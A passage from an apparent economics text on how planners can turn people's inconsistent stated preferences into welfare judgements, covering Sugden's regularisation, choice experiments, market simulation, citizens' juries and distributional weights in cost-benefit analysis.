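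One possible explanation is that the mind has a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2, and that System 2 may be the rational agent. Infante and colleagues doubt this because, on the same theory, conscious reflection evolved later and mainly helps when the automatic processes run into difficulty, so it would not necessarily be able to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

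They also offer a thought experiment in which Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. A second man shares all Joe's feelings but has perfect memory, intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. These facts may still not determine how much enjoyment is worth a small loss of health. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. He could adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but he would be making it up, and the cafeteria manager would learn nothing from it about what Joe prefers.

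People may still have firm preferences about many things. Joe may be quite sure he would rather have either dessert than lose a finger. But contradictory choices are not in themselves evidence of a consistent underlying preference, so debiasers need other evidence that one exists.

A later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An analyst can ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that an agent inside Joe has already worked them out. This answers the complaint about psychology, but the analyst still has to choose between equally coherent preferences, such as preferring cake or preferring fruit wherever the food is displayed.

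### Regularisation

Sugden argues that the health correction makes better sense if it describes the planner's reasoning rather than the patient's. On his reading, the planner makes three choices:

- A descriptive theory, *D*, which is a model of how people choose. *P*(*D*) is the set of all the patterns of preference that the model allows.
- A normative theory, *N*, which lays down the consistency conditions that the planner's own judgements about people's welfare must meet. *P*(*N*) is the set of patterns that meet them.
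- A regularisation function, *ρ*, which turns each pattern in *P*(*D*) into one in *P*(*N*).

In the health correction, *D* is a version of prospect theory and *N* is expected utility theory. The function *ρ* keeps the estimated utilities but sets loss aversion and probability weighting to 1, so that they have no effect. For the woman with back pain, with the standard parameters, it does this:

(*u* = 0.65, λ = 2.25, γ⁺ = 0.61, γ⁻ = 0.69) → (*u* = 0.65, λ = 1, γ⁺ = 1, γ⁻ = 1)

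The left side describes how she answers questions, and the right side is the ranking the planner uses to judge her welfare. The planner doesn't have to claim that she had this ranking in her head all along.

Infante and colleagues compare this with mapping unemployment. The map must show one home for each job seeker, but some people have two addresses and others have none. The mapmaker therefore has to adopt a rule, such as counting the address where someone sleeps most often. The rule does not reveal a true home that the job seeker was unaware of.

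Sugden identifies two conditions that a planner might want the scheme to satisfy. Inclusion requires the descriptive theory to allow every pattern that the normative theory accepts:

*P*(*N*) ⊆ *P*(*D*)

A model that assumed everyone gives losses double weight would fail, because it could not describe someone who weighs gains and losses equally. Conservation requires the planner to leave coherent preferences alone. If ≽ stands for a pattern of preference in *P*(*D*), then

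if ≽ is in *P*(*N*), *ρ*(≽) = ≽

The health correction meets both conditions because expected utility is the special case of prospect theory in which all three parameters equal 1. Suppose a second woman also says she would need a 90% chance of success before risking the treatment, but later says that 20 years with back pain would be as good as the gamble. Both answers imply a utility of 0.90. A model fitted to her own answers gives parameters of 1, so regularisation leaves the 0.90 unchanged.

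Applying the standard parameters to everyone would change her first answer to 0.65 and her second to 0.71, creating a contradiction where there had been none. The scheme formally meets Conservation, but applying average parameters to individuals can defeat its purpose.

A planner also has to explain why people's preferences need to be made consistent. Sugden argues that private citizens are free to make each choice separately, without caring whether their choices are consistent. Officials, however, act on behalf of others, who can reasonably expect consistent reasons for officials' decisions. If a health service values pain relief highly when it funds one drug but much less when it refuses to fund another, the patients who needed the second drug are entitled to an explanation.

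Regularisation makes the planner's own judgements easier to see. For the households near the wood, removing loss aversion turned answers of £100 and £328 into £181. A planner who thinks gains and losses should count equally can use the £181 and approve the road. Another planner may think that taking away something people have a right to is worse than failing to provide it. She would choose a normative theory in which the starting point matters, keep the £328 and reject the road. Both planners have to defend their view about losses under regularisation, whereas debiasing would let the first present £181 as a discovery about what the wood is really worth to the households.

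### Two ways to regularise

The health correction is what Sugden calls structural regularisation, in which the analyst estimates a descriptive model and then changes some of its parameters. The alternative, direct regularisation, fits the normative model straight to the answers, even though another model would describe them better.

For the woman whose answers imply 0.90 and 0.82, a simple direct method is to choose the utility with the smallest total squared distance from both. That is their average, 0.86. Suppose a complete cure for her back pain costs £7,000 a year:

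| Method | Utility of back pain | QALYs gained each year | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.86 | 0.14 | £50,000 |
| Structural | 0.65 | 0.35 | £20,000 |

At NICE's usual limit of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, the health service would reject the cure if it used the direct method and fund it if it used the structural one. Sugden accepts that the direct method may sometimes match people's actual preferences better, and leaves open which method is preferable.

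The structural result is lower than both of the respondent's answers. A debiaser can explain this because prospect theory implies that both questions exaggerated the utility. A planner who makes no claim about errors needs a different reason to use the lower value. One possible reason is that the respondent will never face the gamble in the survey, so the service wants the part of her answers that would carry over to treatments without such a gamble. That is a good reason only if prospect theory separates the parts correctly. If the planner doubts this, 0.86 has the advantage of being close to her answers.

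Even the choice of descriptive theory can depend on convenience. In Tversky and Kahneman's version of prospect theory, people become less sensitive to further gains or losses the farther they are from the reference point. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker left this feature out of their utility function, partly because they wanted a link with expected utility. Sugden considers that choice reasonable for regularisation, where ease of use is a legitimate reason to choose a model. Convenience would be a poor argument for anyone trying to discover true preferences, because a convenient model can still be false.

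With this freedom, officials could try several models and keep the one that favours the drugs they already want to fund. They could do this even if they declare that the result is a judgement, so they should choose and publish the method before they see which treatments would pass.

### Mistakes about the options

Defenders of debiasing don't have to treat every contradiction as an error. The American economist Douglas Bernheim proposed a narrower definition in 2016. A choice is mistaken if it meets two conditions:

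- It rests on a picture of the options, or of what they lead to, that conflicts with the information available to the person.
- The person would choose a different available option in a setting where she pictured the options correctly.

Suppose a questionnaire states that psoriasis is not contagious, but a respondent skims past the sentence and imagines that nobody would touch her if she had it. When an interviewer points out the sentence, she gives life with psoriasis a higher utility. Her first answer was a mistake in Bernheim's sense, so a planner has good reason to use the second.

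Sugden accepts that beliefs about facts can be wrong, but he objects that the definition works only if researchers can find out what picture a person used and identify a setting in which she uses the right one. Neither may be possible if she doesn't decide by forming such a picture and then picking what she likes best. His example is probability weighting. In many experiments on it, people read the exact odds on the page and would presumably repeat them if asked the chance of a prize. They choose *as if* a 90% chance were about 71%, but that doesn't show they believe it is.

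Bernheim's definition therefore supports correcting the answers of respondents who misread the size of a risk or misunderstood how they would pay. Surveyors can look for such people with simple comprehension questions. The definition gives much less support to a formula that adjusts the answers of people who understood the question.

Hausman's defence starts from the view that to prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher after considering everything one thinks relevant. Satisfying someone's preference doesn't always make her better off, because she may be misinformed or may be putting others first. But people usually know a good deal about what is good for them, so their preferences are evidence of their welfare. An analyst should give that evidence less weight when inattention, inertia or exaggerated optimism has affected it.

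Infante and colleagues reply that Hausman himself accepts that sound reasoning may fail to rank some pairs of options, so correcting the flaws in someone's reasoning may not reveal a preference. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, report Hausman's answer that attributing a hidden preference to someone can be useful even if no such preference exists in her mind. He regards the attribution as an account of what matters most to her, which she can accept or dispute. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

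Hausman's version is close to regularisation, except that the person has a chance to object. Researchers can test this kind of account by showing people where their answers contradict each other.

### What people do when they see their contradictions

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with Allais's gambles and a related problem, then gave them written arguments for and against their choices. Few changed their minds. In 2024 Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the exercise with Savage's argument and also found that the contradictions persisted.

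In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) obtained a different result by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mainly Ohio State University students, saw six rules illustrated with coloured circles that stood for lotteries. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Under another, independence, a choice between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. People break this rule when they choose Allais's Gambles 1 and 4. For each rule, participants decided whether to have their choice determined by the rule or to choose for themselves, with real prizes of up to $30.

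About 85% of participants wanted the rules used to make choices for them. As a check on whether they would accept any rule, they were also offered the opposite of each one, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10% accepted those. Yet when participants chose between lotteries, those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

The researchers showed participants each case where their lottery choices contradicted a rule they had adopted. Participants could then change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. In a second experiment, the researchers presented independence and its opposite to 500 people online.

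| Rule broken | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All the opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The remaining responses were mostly cases where people changed their lotteries but still broke the rule, or changed both the lotteries and the rule.

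The overall 47% suggests that people regard many of their contradictions as mistakes, and that they usually think the choice was wrong rather than the rule. But the results for independence are much weaker. Online participants were as willing to change their lotteries to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Some of them probably didn't understand either rule, or were doing what they thought was expected of them.

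Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. People were reliably more willing to revise for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is no longer available. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules.

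Benjamin and colleagues made the rules easier to understand by breaking independence down into six simpler conditions. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. When a student had chosen differently in two versions of the same problem, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change either choice, both or neither. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

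Students might have changed their answers to please the researchers, so the researchers also asked them to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so they weren't simply changing their answers whenever someone asked. This comparison can't rule out embarrassment as a reason, because only students who had contradicted themselves had anything to be embarrassed about.

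One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Students' choices still depended on a counterfactual reference point, a comparison with something that might have happened but hadn't. This is a problem for the health correction, which removes the influence of reference points because it treats them as irrelevant. The experiment used only probabilities of 25% and 50%, so it provides little evidence about how people would reconsider their answers to questions about a 1% risk of death.

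These experiments give debiasers some of the evidence they need. When a student looks at two of her choices, says they ought to agree and changes one, we can reasonably conclude that she doesn't stand by the original pair. Her revision is better evidence of a mistake than the contradiction alone. The experiments also give planners some reason to use transitive rankings, since many people seem to want their own rankings to be transitive.

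But a revised answer may not reveal a preference the person already had. A resident who sees that she would pay £100 for the wood but demand £328 to accept its loss might settle on £200 because the interviewer has asked for one number. Researchers could test for this by showing some people the £100 first and others the £328 first. If people's final answers stayed close to whichever amount they saw first, reflection would have made those answers consistent but no less arbitrary.

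Letting people revise their answers would also test whether the health correction removes bias. If most people who gave the same answers as the woman with back pain settled on 0.86 after seeing both figures, it would be hard to maintain that their true valuation was 0.65. Officials who used the correction as regularisation could still defend 0.65, but they would have to explain why their rule should override what people say after careful thought.

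### Public budgets and private choices

A tax-funded health service has to choose between funding a hip operation and a cancer drug, whether or not anyone's preferences are consistent. It can't leave the choice to each patient, because patients share the budget. Sugden argues that consulting citizens in this situation is the opposite of paternalism, since the officials are the ones who need help. Officials lose very little by giving up the claim to know people's true preferences. They can still explain how they turned inconsistent answers into a ranking, and citizens can criticise the method.

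Private choices are different because the person can usually decide for herself. Sunstein and Thaler reply that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter. That gives the manager a reason to think about where to put the cake, but it doesn't show that a customer who takes the cake has made a mistake.

Sunstein and Thaler also appeal to New Year's resolutions. Few people resolve to drink more, which suggests that they regard their heavier drinking as a mistake. Collins (2018) describes Sugden's reply in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's 2018 book. At New Year, a woman resolves to drink less, and later she orders an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. Neither setting is neutral, because the restaurant encourages drinking and New Year encourages resolutions. If she thinks in the restaurant that people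 shouldn't follow resolutions too strictly, she has changed her mind rather than lost control. The argument is much less convincing for someone who tells her friends, as she orders, that she wishes she could stop.

Sugden doesn't rule out governments using regularisation to steer private choices. A minister could use a regularised ranking to decide which meals a cafeteria should display first, but would have to say openly that the government is promoting its own judgement of what is good for people. The minister could not claim merely to be helping them do what they truly prefer.

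Some private decisions resemble public ones because people hand them over to someone else. A saver who asks a financial adviser to choose her investments may give inconsistent answers to a questionnaire about risk. She wants the adviser to follow a consistent plan that reflects her attitudes, though she may have little idea what that plan would be. The adviser can make her answers consistent with her permission, and she can take her money elsewhere if she dislikes the result. A patient whose treatment the health service refuses to fund often has no such choice, so she has a stronger claim to know which rules were used to turn people's answers into the number behind the decision.

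## Can decisions use the answers without assuming consistent preferences?

Debiasing and regularisation both give the planner a consistent ranking for each person, but other methods don't need one. Sugden would measure what people will pay in conditions as close as possible to a market. Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel would rank two options only when a person's choices between them never conflict. Other researchers ask citizens to discuss the decision or divide the budget themselves.

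### Surplus without consistent preferences

If someone pays £12 for a concert ticket but would have paid up to £20, economists say she gains a surplus of £8. They usually define surplus by assuming coherent preferences, but Sugden (2005), in *Coping with Preference Anomalies in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, assumes only that people are price-sensitive, which is a much weaker condition. Let *T* be any transaction, such as buying the ticket for £12, and let (*T*, *x*) be the same transaction with an extra payment of *x*. A person is price-sensitive if, whenever she would accept (*T*, *x*), she would at that moment also accept *T* with any smaller extra payment. Her surplus is the largest *x* at which she would still accept (*T*, *x*).

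In Sugden's example, a woman sells a good at 10:30 for £10, the least she would accept. At 10:35 someone offers to sell it back to her, but she would now pay at most £5. Her choices contradict each other, because if £10 exactly made up for losing the good, she should be willing to return the £10 to get it back. But she is price-sensitive both times, so her surplus is well defined each time. If the buyer had paid £12, she would have gained £2, and if she could buy the good back for £3, she would gain another £2. The planner can add these amounts to other people's without deciding whether the good is really worth £5 or £10 to her.

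Analysts can also calculate surplus from how much people buy. Suppose the price of a trip to the beach rises from £2 to £4, and a regular visitor cuts her trips from ten a year to six. She loses £2 on each of the six trips she still makes, or £12. She loses between nothing and £2 on each of the four she gives up, because she would pay £2 for it but not £4. Her total loss is between £12 and £20. Analysts can narrow this range by looking at the price rise in smaller steps. If her trips fall steadily as the price rises, the loss is £16.

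Sugden cares about surplus because competition tends to create it. If one person would sell a bicycle for £40 and another would pay £60, a trader can buy it for £45 and sell it for £55, leaving each of them £5 better off by their own valuation. Rival traders then offer sellers more and charge buyers less, until a single price remains and nobody can profit by arranging another deal. Sugden showed in 2004 that this result requires only that consumers are price-sensitive and that traders can predict their aggregate behaviour. He proposes that cost-benefit analysis should imitate such a market for goods that real markets fail to supply.

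### The closest market analogue

To value free access to a beach, an analyst has to imagine a way of paying for it. Visitors might pay at the gate, buy an annual permit or spend more on fuel to get there. Residents might vote on a tax to keep the beach open. If people's preferences were coherent, every payment method would give the same value. When the values differ, Sugden's rule is to choose the closest market analogue, the method that most resembles buying something in a competitive market.

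An obvious alternative is to base the survey question on how people will actually pay for the project. Sugden calls this the actual finance principle and rejects it, although Brennan (2014), in *Behavioral economics and policy evaluation*, mistakenly presents it as Sugden's proposal. Sugden points out that analysts don't usually ask taxpayers what they would pay in tax for a new road. They work out how much drivers value their time from other choices between time and money.

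Surveyors who use the closest market analogue question people as consumers rather than citizens. To value protection from ultraviolet radiation, they would ask what respondents would pay for a sunscreen or a drug that protected only themselves, rather than asking about a tax to protect everybody. Sugden gives the example of an able-bodied man who thinks society should pay for wheelchair ramps but would give nothing to a charity that builds them. His opinion may be a good reason to build ramps, but it isn't part of his surplus.

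Existence value is harder to handle. A tour company can charge people to see Rwanda's mountain gorillas, but nobody can sell the gorillas' survival to one person at a time. Sugden accepts that his kind of cost-benefit analysis may have to leave such values out. An analysis of the *Exxon Valdez* spill would then omit most of the $2.8 billion that American households said they would pay to prevent another one. Officials could still consider that figure separately, but they would lose the single total that makes cost-benefit analysis convenient.

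### Valuing a loss when it happens

Market simulation uses willingness to pay (WTP) for gains in surplus and willingness to accept (WTA) for losses. That seems to favour the £328 households want for giving up the wood over the £100 they would pay to keep it. But Sugden doesn't think asking people their WTA today is necessarily the best way to predict the loss.

Sugden gives the example of a man who plans each morning to drink moderately, drinks heavily in the evening and regrets it the next day. A bar owner makes money by predicting what the man will order in the bar, whatever he planned or later wishes he had done. Competitive markets generally respond to what people will pay at the moment of consumption. He concludes that an analyst should predict what a benefit or loss will be worth to people when it occurs, even if they now expect to value it differently.

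Loss aversion may have faded by then. People given chocolates in experiments start to treat them as their own within minutes, which suggests that reference points change quickly. If so, the £328 overstates the lasting loss of the wood and the £100 understates the long-run gain from a new one. The road, worth £2 million to drivers, passes if the lasting loss averages less than £200 for each of the 10,000 households. Sugden cites evidence from the economist John List that experience of trading changes WTA much more than WTP, so the lasting value may be closer to £100.

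The sense of loss doesn't always fade. Sugden mentions the Hetch Hetchy valley in California. The government approved its flooding in 1913, and many Californians still regret that decision. Residents who have walked in a wood since childhood might feel the same about losing it, so the long-run figure could stay high. The council can use market simulation to work out which quantity it needs, but an ordinary survey doesn't measure that quantity.

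Sugden conjectures that a different question might predict it better, though this needs testing. The question is how much extra money a person would find as desirable as receiving the good, so she doesn't have to imagine losing anything. In the mug experiments, students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at slightly more than buyers would pay and far less than sellers wanted.

Sugden also prefers evidence of what people do, where it exists. In *Market simulation and the provision of public goods* (2009), he argues that decisions about public goods should reflect the values people reveal "at the point of consumption", and that analysts can infer these from house prices. A family that pays more for a house near a wood is paying for something it will use every week. The gap between WTP and WTA may be smaller for such values. But house prices can't show what the wood is worth to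 visitors from the next town.

### Leaving out voluntary deals

Sugden (2023) limits the method further in *Voluntariness and the bounds of cost–benefit analysis*. He says the analyst should ignore any effect that reaches people through deals they freely accept. Suppose the government pays a rail company to run faster trains. Taxpayers can't refuse to fund the subsidy, so it counts as a cost. Drivers get emptier roads without anyone asking them to pay, so this counts as a benefit. Passengers' gains don't count, because the company and its customers can agree fares between themselves.

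The limit can change whether a regulation is judged worthwhile. When the US Department of Transportation analysed rules requiring manufacturers to sell a larger share of fuel-efficient cars, fuel savings made up 84% of the benefits. Cass Sunstein defends counting these savings because he thinks buyers mistakenly neglect fuel costs. In a study he cites, buyers would pay only $0.15 to $0.38 extra for each $1 a car was officially expected to save on fuel.

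Sugden would count lower emissions, manufacturers' profits and the effect of changed car prices on buyers, but not the fuel savings. Buyers may like other things about a car that uses more fuel, or they may distrust the official ratings. The study used ratings that officials had just corrected because manufacturers had overstated them, so distrust would have been reasonable. If a rule had $10 billion in benefits, divided in the same proportions as the department's estimate, and $5 billion in costs, removing the fuel savings alone would turn a net gain of $5 billion into a net loss of $3.4 billion.

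Sugden still needs a consistent value for things that people can't buy individually. To value emptier roads, for example, the UK government used a single figure for travel time, which it averaged from many people's choices. Sugden calls that figure a regularisation. Market simulation therefore leaves a planner with fewer values to make consistent, but not none.

### Markets and welfare

The main objection is that a market that gives people what they want at the time may not make them better off. The man in the bar, for example, might spend £30 on drinks and regret it. Robinson and Hammitt (2011), in *Behavioral Economics and the Conduct of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argue that analysts should instead describe preferences that are reasonably well-informed and thoughtful.

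Sugden replies that his method doesn't claim to measure welfare. He compares it to national income accounting, which rests on partly arbitrary conventions but is useful because everyone follows the same ones. People who disagree about what is good for society may all want to know how much surplus a road would create, and can then weigh that against whatever else they care about. Shared conventions also help a project's opponents check its sponsor's figures.

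Brennan's more damaging objection concerns consent. In a real market, both sides agree to the deal. In cost-benefit analysis the agreement is hypothetical, because the households near the wood never sold it and may receive nothing when it is lost. Sugden's reasons for valuing voluntary exchange therefore don't justify building the road. His comparison with national income survives this objection, but it shows only that surplus is a useful statistic, and the council needs another reason to act on it.

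### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base a standard of welfare directly on choice. Option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. If she chooses A in some situations and B in others, the planner leaves them unranked.

The situations can differ in what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, which are features that may affect a choice but that the planner regards as irrelevant to welfare, such as which option is labelled "status quo". To identify them, Bernheim and Rangel consider which features still apply when a planner chooses on someone's behalf. A red car is still red, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which the person would have chosen no longer applies in the same way, so it is an ancillary condition.

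This ranking can't be circular. Suppose that A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A person who could have any of the three would never choose any of them, because a better one would always be available. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. This property is compatible with the preference reversals that behavioural economists have found, although Brennan thinks it rules them out. Someone who chooses A under one wording and B under another leaves the two unranked.

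The ranking produces a range of values. Suppose a woman would pay £20 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 100,000 but would want £60 to go without the reduction. These amounts are small enough that the planner can ignore their effect on her income and treat both questions as a choice between the risk reduction and *m* pounds, with a different starting point in each.

| Amount of money, *m* | Her choice if she starts with the money | Her choice if she starts with the improvement | Ranking |
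|---|---|---|---|
| Less than £20 | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement is better |
| Between £20 and £60 | Money | Improvement | Unranked |
| More than £60 | Money | Money | Money is better |

Bernheim and Rangel define two corresponding measures of compensation. If she lost the improvement, any payment above £60 would leave her better off by this standard, and any below £20 would leave her worse off. Between those amounts, the planner can't tell whether she would be better or worse off.

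The range is often enough to make a decision. If £20 and £60 are the average limits across the population, a road scheme that prevents ten deaths is worth between £20 million and £60 million. It should go ahead if it costs £15 million but not if it costs £70 million. If it costs £30 million, the answers are not enough to decide.

The households' loss from the road through the wood lies between £1 million and £3.28 million, so a £2 million gain to drivers does not settle the decision. If the council repeated the survey under conditions like those in Quebec, where WTA was at most 1.2 times WTP, and households still offered £100, the range would shrink to between £1 million and £1.2 million. The drivers' gain would then exceed the households' loss, and the road would be approved. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their standard approaches the conventional one as contradictions become small, so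 a planner who adopts it loses little if people are nearly consistent.

### When the range is too wide

Ranges can be too wide to be useful, and more research can make them wider. Each new question format that the planner accepts may add another conflicting choice and can never remove one. If people offer more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one, the range has to include both amounts.

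Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, which is not evidence that the visitors want to be hit by a car. In a survey, the planner could exclude people who thought that a yearly payment of £20 was monthly, or who mistook a question about compensation for the start of a negotiation. If the people who thought they were negotiating gave most of the very high answers, excluding them would lower the top of the range.

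Asking people which of their answers should count doesn't solve the problem because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, their reply is one more choice, and the planner would need a reason to give it more authority than the others. The students who revised their contradictory investment choices may have understood the options better the second time, which would be a reason to favor the revised choices. If they only wanted to look consistent, the planner would have to count both the revised choices and the original ones.

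Brennan objects that officials still have to decide which choices to disregard. They do, but this method requires them to say what the person misunderstood, and critics can check the evidence and recalculate the range with the excluded answers put back. Welfare standards that rely less on choice also have problems. Bernheim later argued that attempts to infer well-being from choices, or to measure it directly, face serious conceptual difficulties.

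Reaching no verdict on the road can also be correct, because it leaves the council to decide whether the households have a right to the wood.

### Asking citizens to deliberate

Sugden notes that people who see cost-benefit analysis as imitating an ideal political process, rather than a market, might turn to citizens' juries. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence, discusses it for several days and makes a recommendation. NICE set up a similar body, the 30-member Citizens Council. In 2006 the council considered the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. Of the 27 participating members, 21 thought NICE should make some allowance for it in exceptional cases. NICE declined to adopt the rule because the money would have to come from other patients whom nobody could identify.

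The council gave NICE a recommendation with reasons that NICE could respond to. It didn't need to work out a consistent set of values for each member. But officials can't tell from a recommendation about exceptional cases how much more to spend on one, so they still need a figure from another source.

Group valuation is meant to provide figures by letting people talk before they answer. Jasper Kenter and colleagues tried this in the Solomon Islands in 2011, using choice experiments about the benefits villagers get from tropical forest. At first, people's answers implied they would pay about 30% of their household income for these benefits. After group exercises and discussion, they became unwilling to trade the benefits for money. Discussion may have shown that the 30% was never a meaningful price, but it didn't give the researchers a better one.

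In participatory value evaluation, respondents divide a public budget. In a study reported in 2021 by the Dutch researchers Niek Mouter, Paul Koster and Thijs Dekker, about 2,500 people from the Amsterdam region chose among 16 transport projects with a budget of €100 million. Projects for road safety, cyclists and pedestrians did relatively well, while projects for drivers did better in a conventional cost-benefit analysis. Both methods are meant to reflect the preferences of the same public. However, respondents who spend a shared budget can consider who deserves help, whereas cost-benefit analysis mainly counts what travellers would pay for their own journeys.

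Dividing a budget makes people face trade-offs between projects, but it doesn't prevent framing effects. A cycling scheme might attract more support if researchers listed it as three separate routes. To value each feature of a project, analysts usually fit a model that assumes consistent preferences. Officials can avoid that assumption by using the share of people who chose each project, but those shares apply only to the list and budget that respondents saw.

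### Small groups and self-selected ones

A jury is a very small sample. If 60% of the public supports a scheme and officials pick 30 people at random, there is about a one in ten chance that most of the 30 will oppose it, even before anyone tries to persuade them. People who can spare several days may also differ from those who can't, and confident speakers can sway the other jurors.

Defenders can reply that a jury is meant to show what ordinary people conclude once they know the facts and have heard one another's reasons, which a survey of uninformed people can't show. That is a fair reply, but it implies that separate juries that hear the same evidence should usually reach similar conclusions. If three juries recommend the road and three reject it, a council that had paid for only one would have mistaken a chance result for the public's considered view.

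Budget exercises can include far more people. About 30,000 Dutch residents took part in one that Mouter and colleagues ran in 2020 on how to relax Covid restrictions. Most of them volunteered, and even a large group of volunteers may care unusually strongly about the subject, so the researchers also recruited a smaller, representative panel. A council could similarly combine two methods for the wood, using a jury to find out which reasons people still accept after discussion and a representative sample to find out how many people accept them.

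### Delegating to elected representatives

Brennan tentatively prefers what he calls democratic delegation, in which voters elect representatives who decide when people's willingness to pay is a bad guide and what to use instead. He notes that democracies already do this. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration decides which medicines require a prescription, so patients don't have to judge the risks themselves. Even when survey answers are consistent, elected bodies still have to decide who should bear a project's costs and whether it violates anyone's rights.

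Brennan admits that organised interests can capture such bodies and that officials make the same mistakes as everyone else. Elections also give voters little control over any one project, because a councillor who supports the road may win because of their positions on schools and taxes. Representatives who have the authority to decide also still need a method for deciding.

He therefore suggests three principles for them. They should consider treating cost-benefit analysis as a simulation of markets, as Sugden does. They should demand very strong evidence before concluding that people's choices don't reflect what they want. And they should stop calling a choice a mistake if the person keeps making it after hearing why it is supposedly wrong.

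Brennan applies the last principle to himself. He owns several vintage guitars that he could sell for more than he would pay for them. He knows that keeping them looks irrational but does so anyway, perhaps because he distrusts unknown buyers or fears he couldn't find similar guitars. By the same principle, if households see their answers of £100 and £328 together and stand by both, the council shouldn't treat either as an error.

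## How should many people's values be combined?

A council that has settled on a value for each household still has to turn thousands of values into one decision. The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to add up what the gainers would pay, subtract the losers' losses, and approve the project if the total is positive. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Kaldor and Hicks, who proposed the two compensation tests applied earlier to the road through the wood. A project can pass even if the gainers never compensate the losers, as long as they could.

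### Income and influence

Suppose a council can send lorries down either of two streets. Sue lives in one and earns £20,000 a year, while David lives in the other and earns £80,000. Each would give up 0.5% of their income to be rid of the lorries, which is £100 for Sue and £400 for David. If the council's rule is to compare these sums, it will send the lorries down Sue's street, whichever street they use now. David could pay Sue £250, and both would be better off than if the lorries used his street, but the rule doesn't require him to pay her.

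David has more influence because of what a pound is worth to him. For small changes,

WTP ≈ gain in utility ÷ utility of one more pound

An extra pound matters less to someone with an income of £80,000, so they would pay more for the same relief from noise. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that when income affects choices only in this way, it changes a person's willingness to pay for everything by the same percentage. David would then pay more than Sue for clean air and parks as well as for quiet.

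A traditional defence of the test is that people who lose from one project will gain from another, so nearly everyone gains overall across many projects. That may happen if gains are distributed at random. But Sue would lose all ten times if the council decided ten cases like this one by the same rule.

### Distributional weights

The most direct remedy is to count a pound for more when it goes to a poorer person. The usual formula is

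weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^ε

where ε, the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when income rises by 1%. If ε is 0, a pound is worth the same to everyone and the weights disappear. With a median income of £40,000 and the lorries now in David's street, the results are:

| ε | Sue's weight | David's weight | Sue's weighted loss | David's weighted gain | Move the lorries? |
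|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | £100 | £400 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | £200 | £200 | Tie |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | £246 | £162 | No |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | £283 | £141 | No |

All three positive values have some support. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible. The ministry uses 1.0 for discounting and 1.3 for distributional weights. The 1.3 figure matches an estimate that Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell made in 2008 from happiness surveys.

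Both uses assume that an extra pound is worth less to richer people. One reason for discounting is that people will probably be richer in future. The government discounts most benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but health benefits at only 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as incomes rise. The two-point difference is the effect of expected growth when ε is 1.0. If ε were 1.3, the difference would be 2.6 points and the standard rate would be 4.1%, so a benefit of £1,000 in 30 years would be worth about £300 today instead of £356. It is hard to see why ε should be higher when comparing David with Sue than when comparing this generation with the next.

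The choice of ε is partly moral. The formula counts everyone's utility equally and adjusts only for how much utility an extra pound brings at different incomes. Someone who thinks the worst-off should have priority even when the gains in utility are equal would want to give poorer people more weight than this. The formula also treats people with equal incomes alike, although a disabled woman with £20,000 may have much higher costs than a neighbour with the same income.

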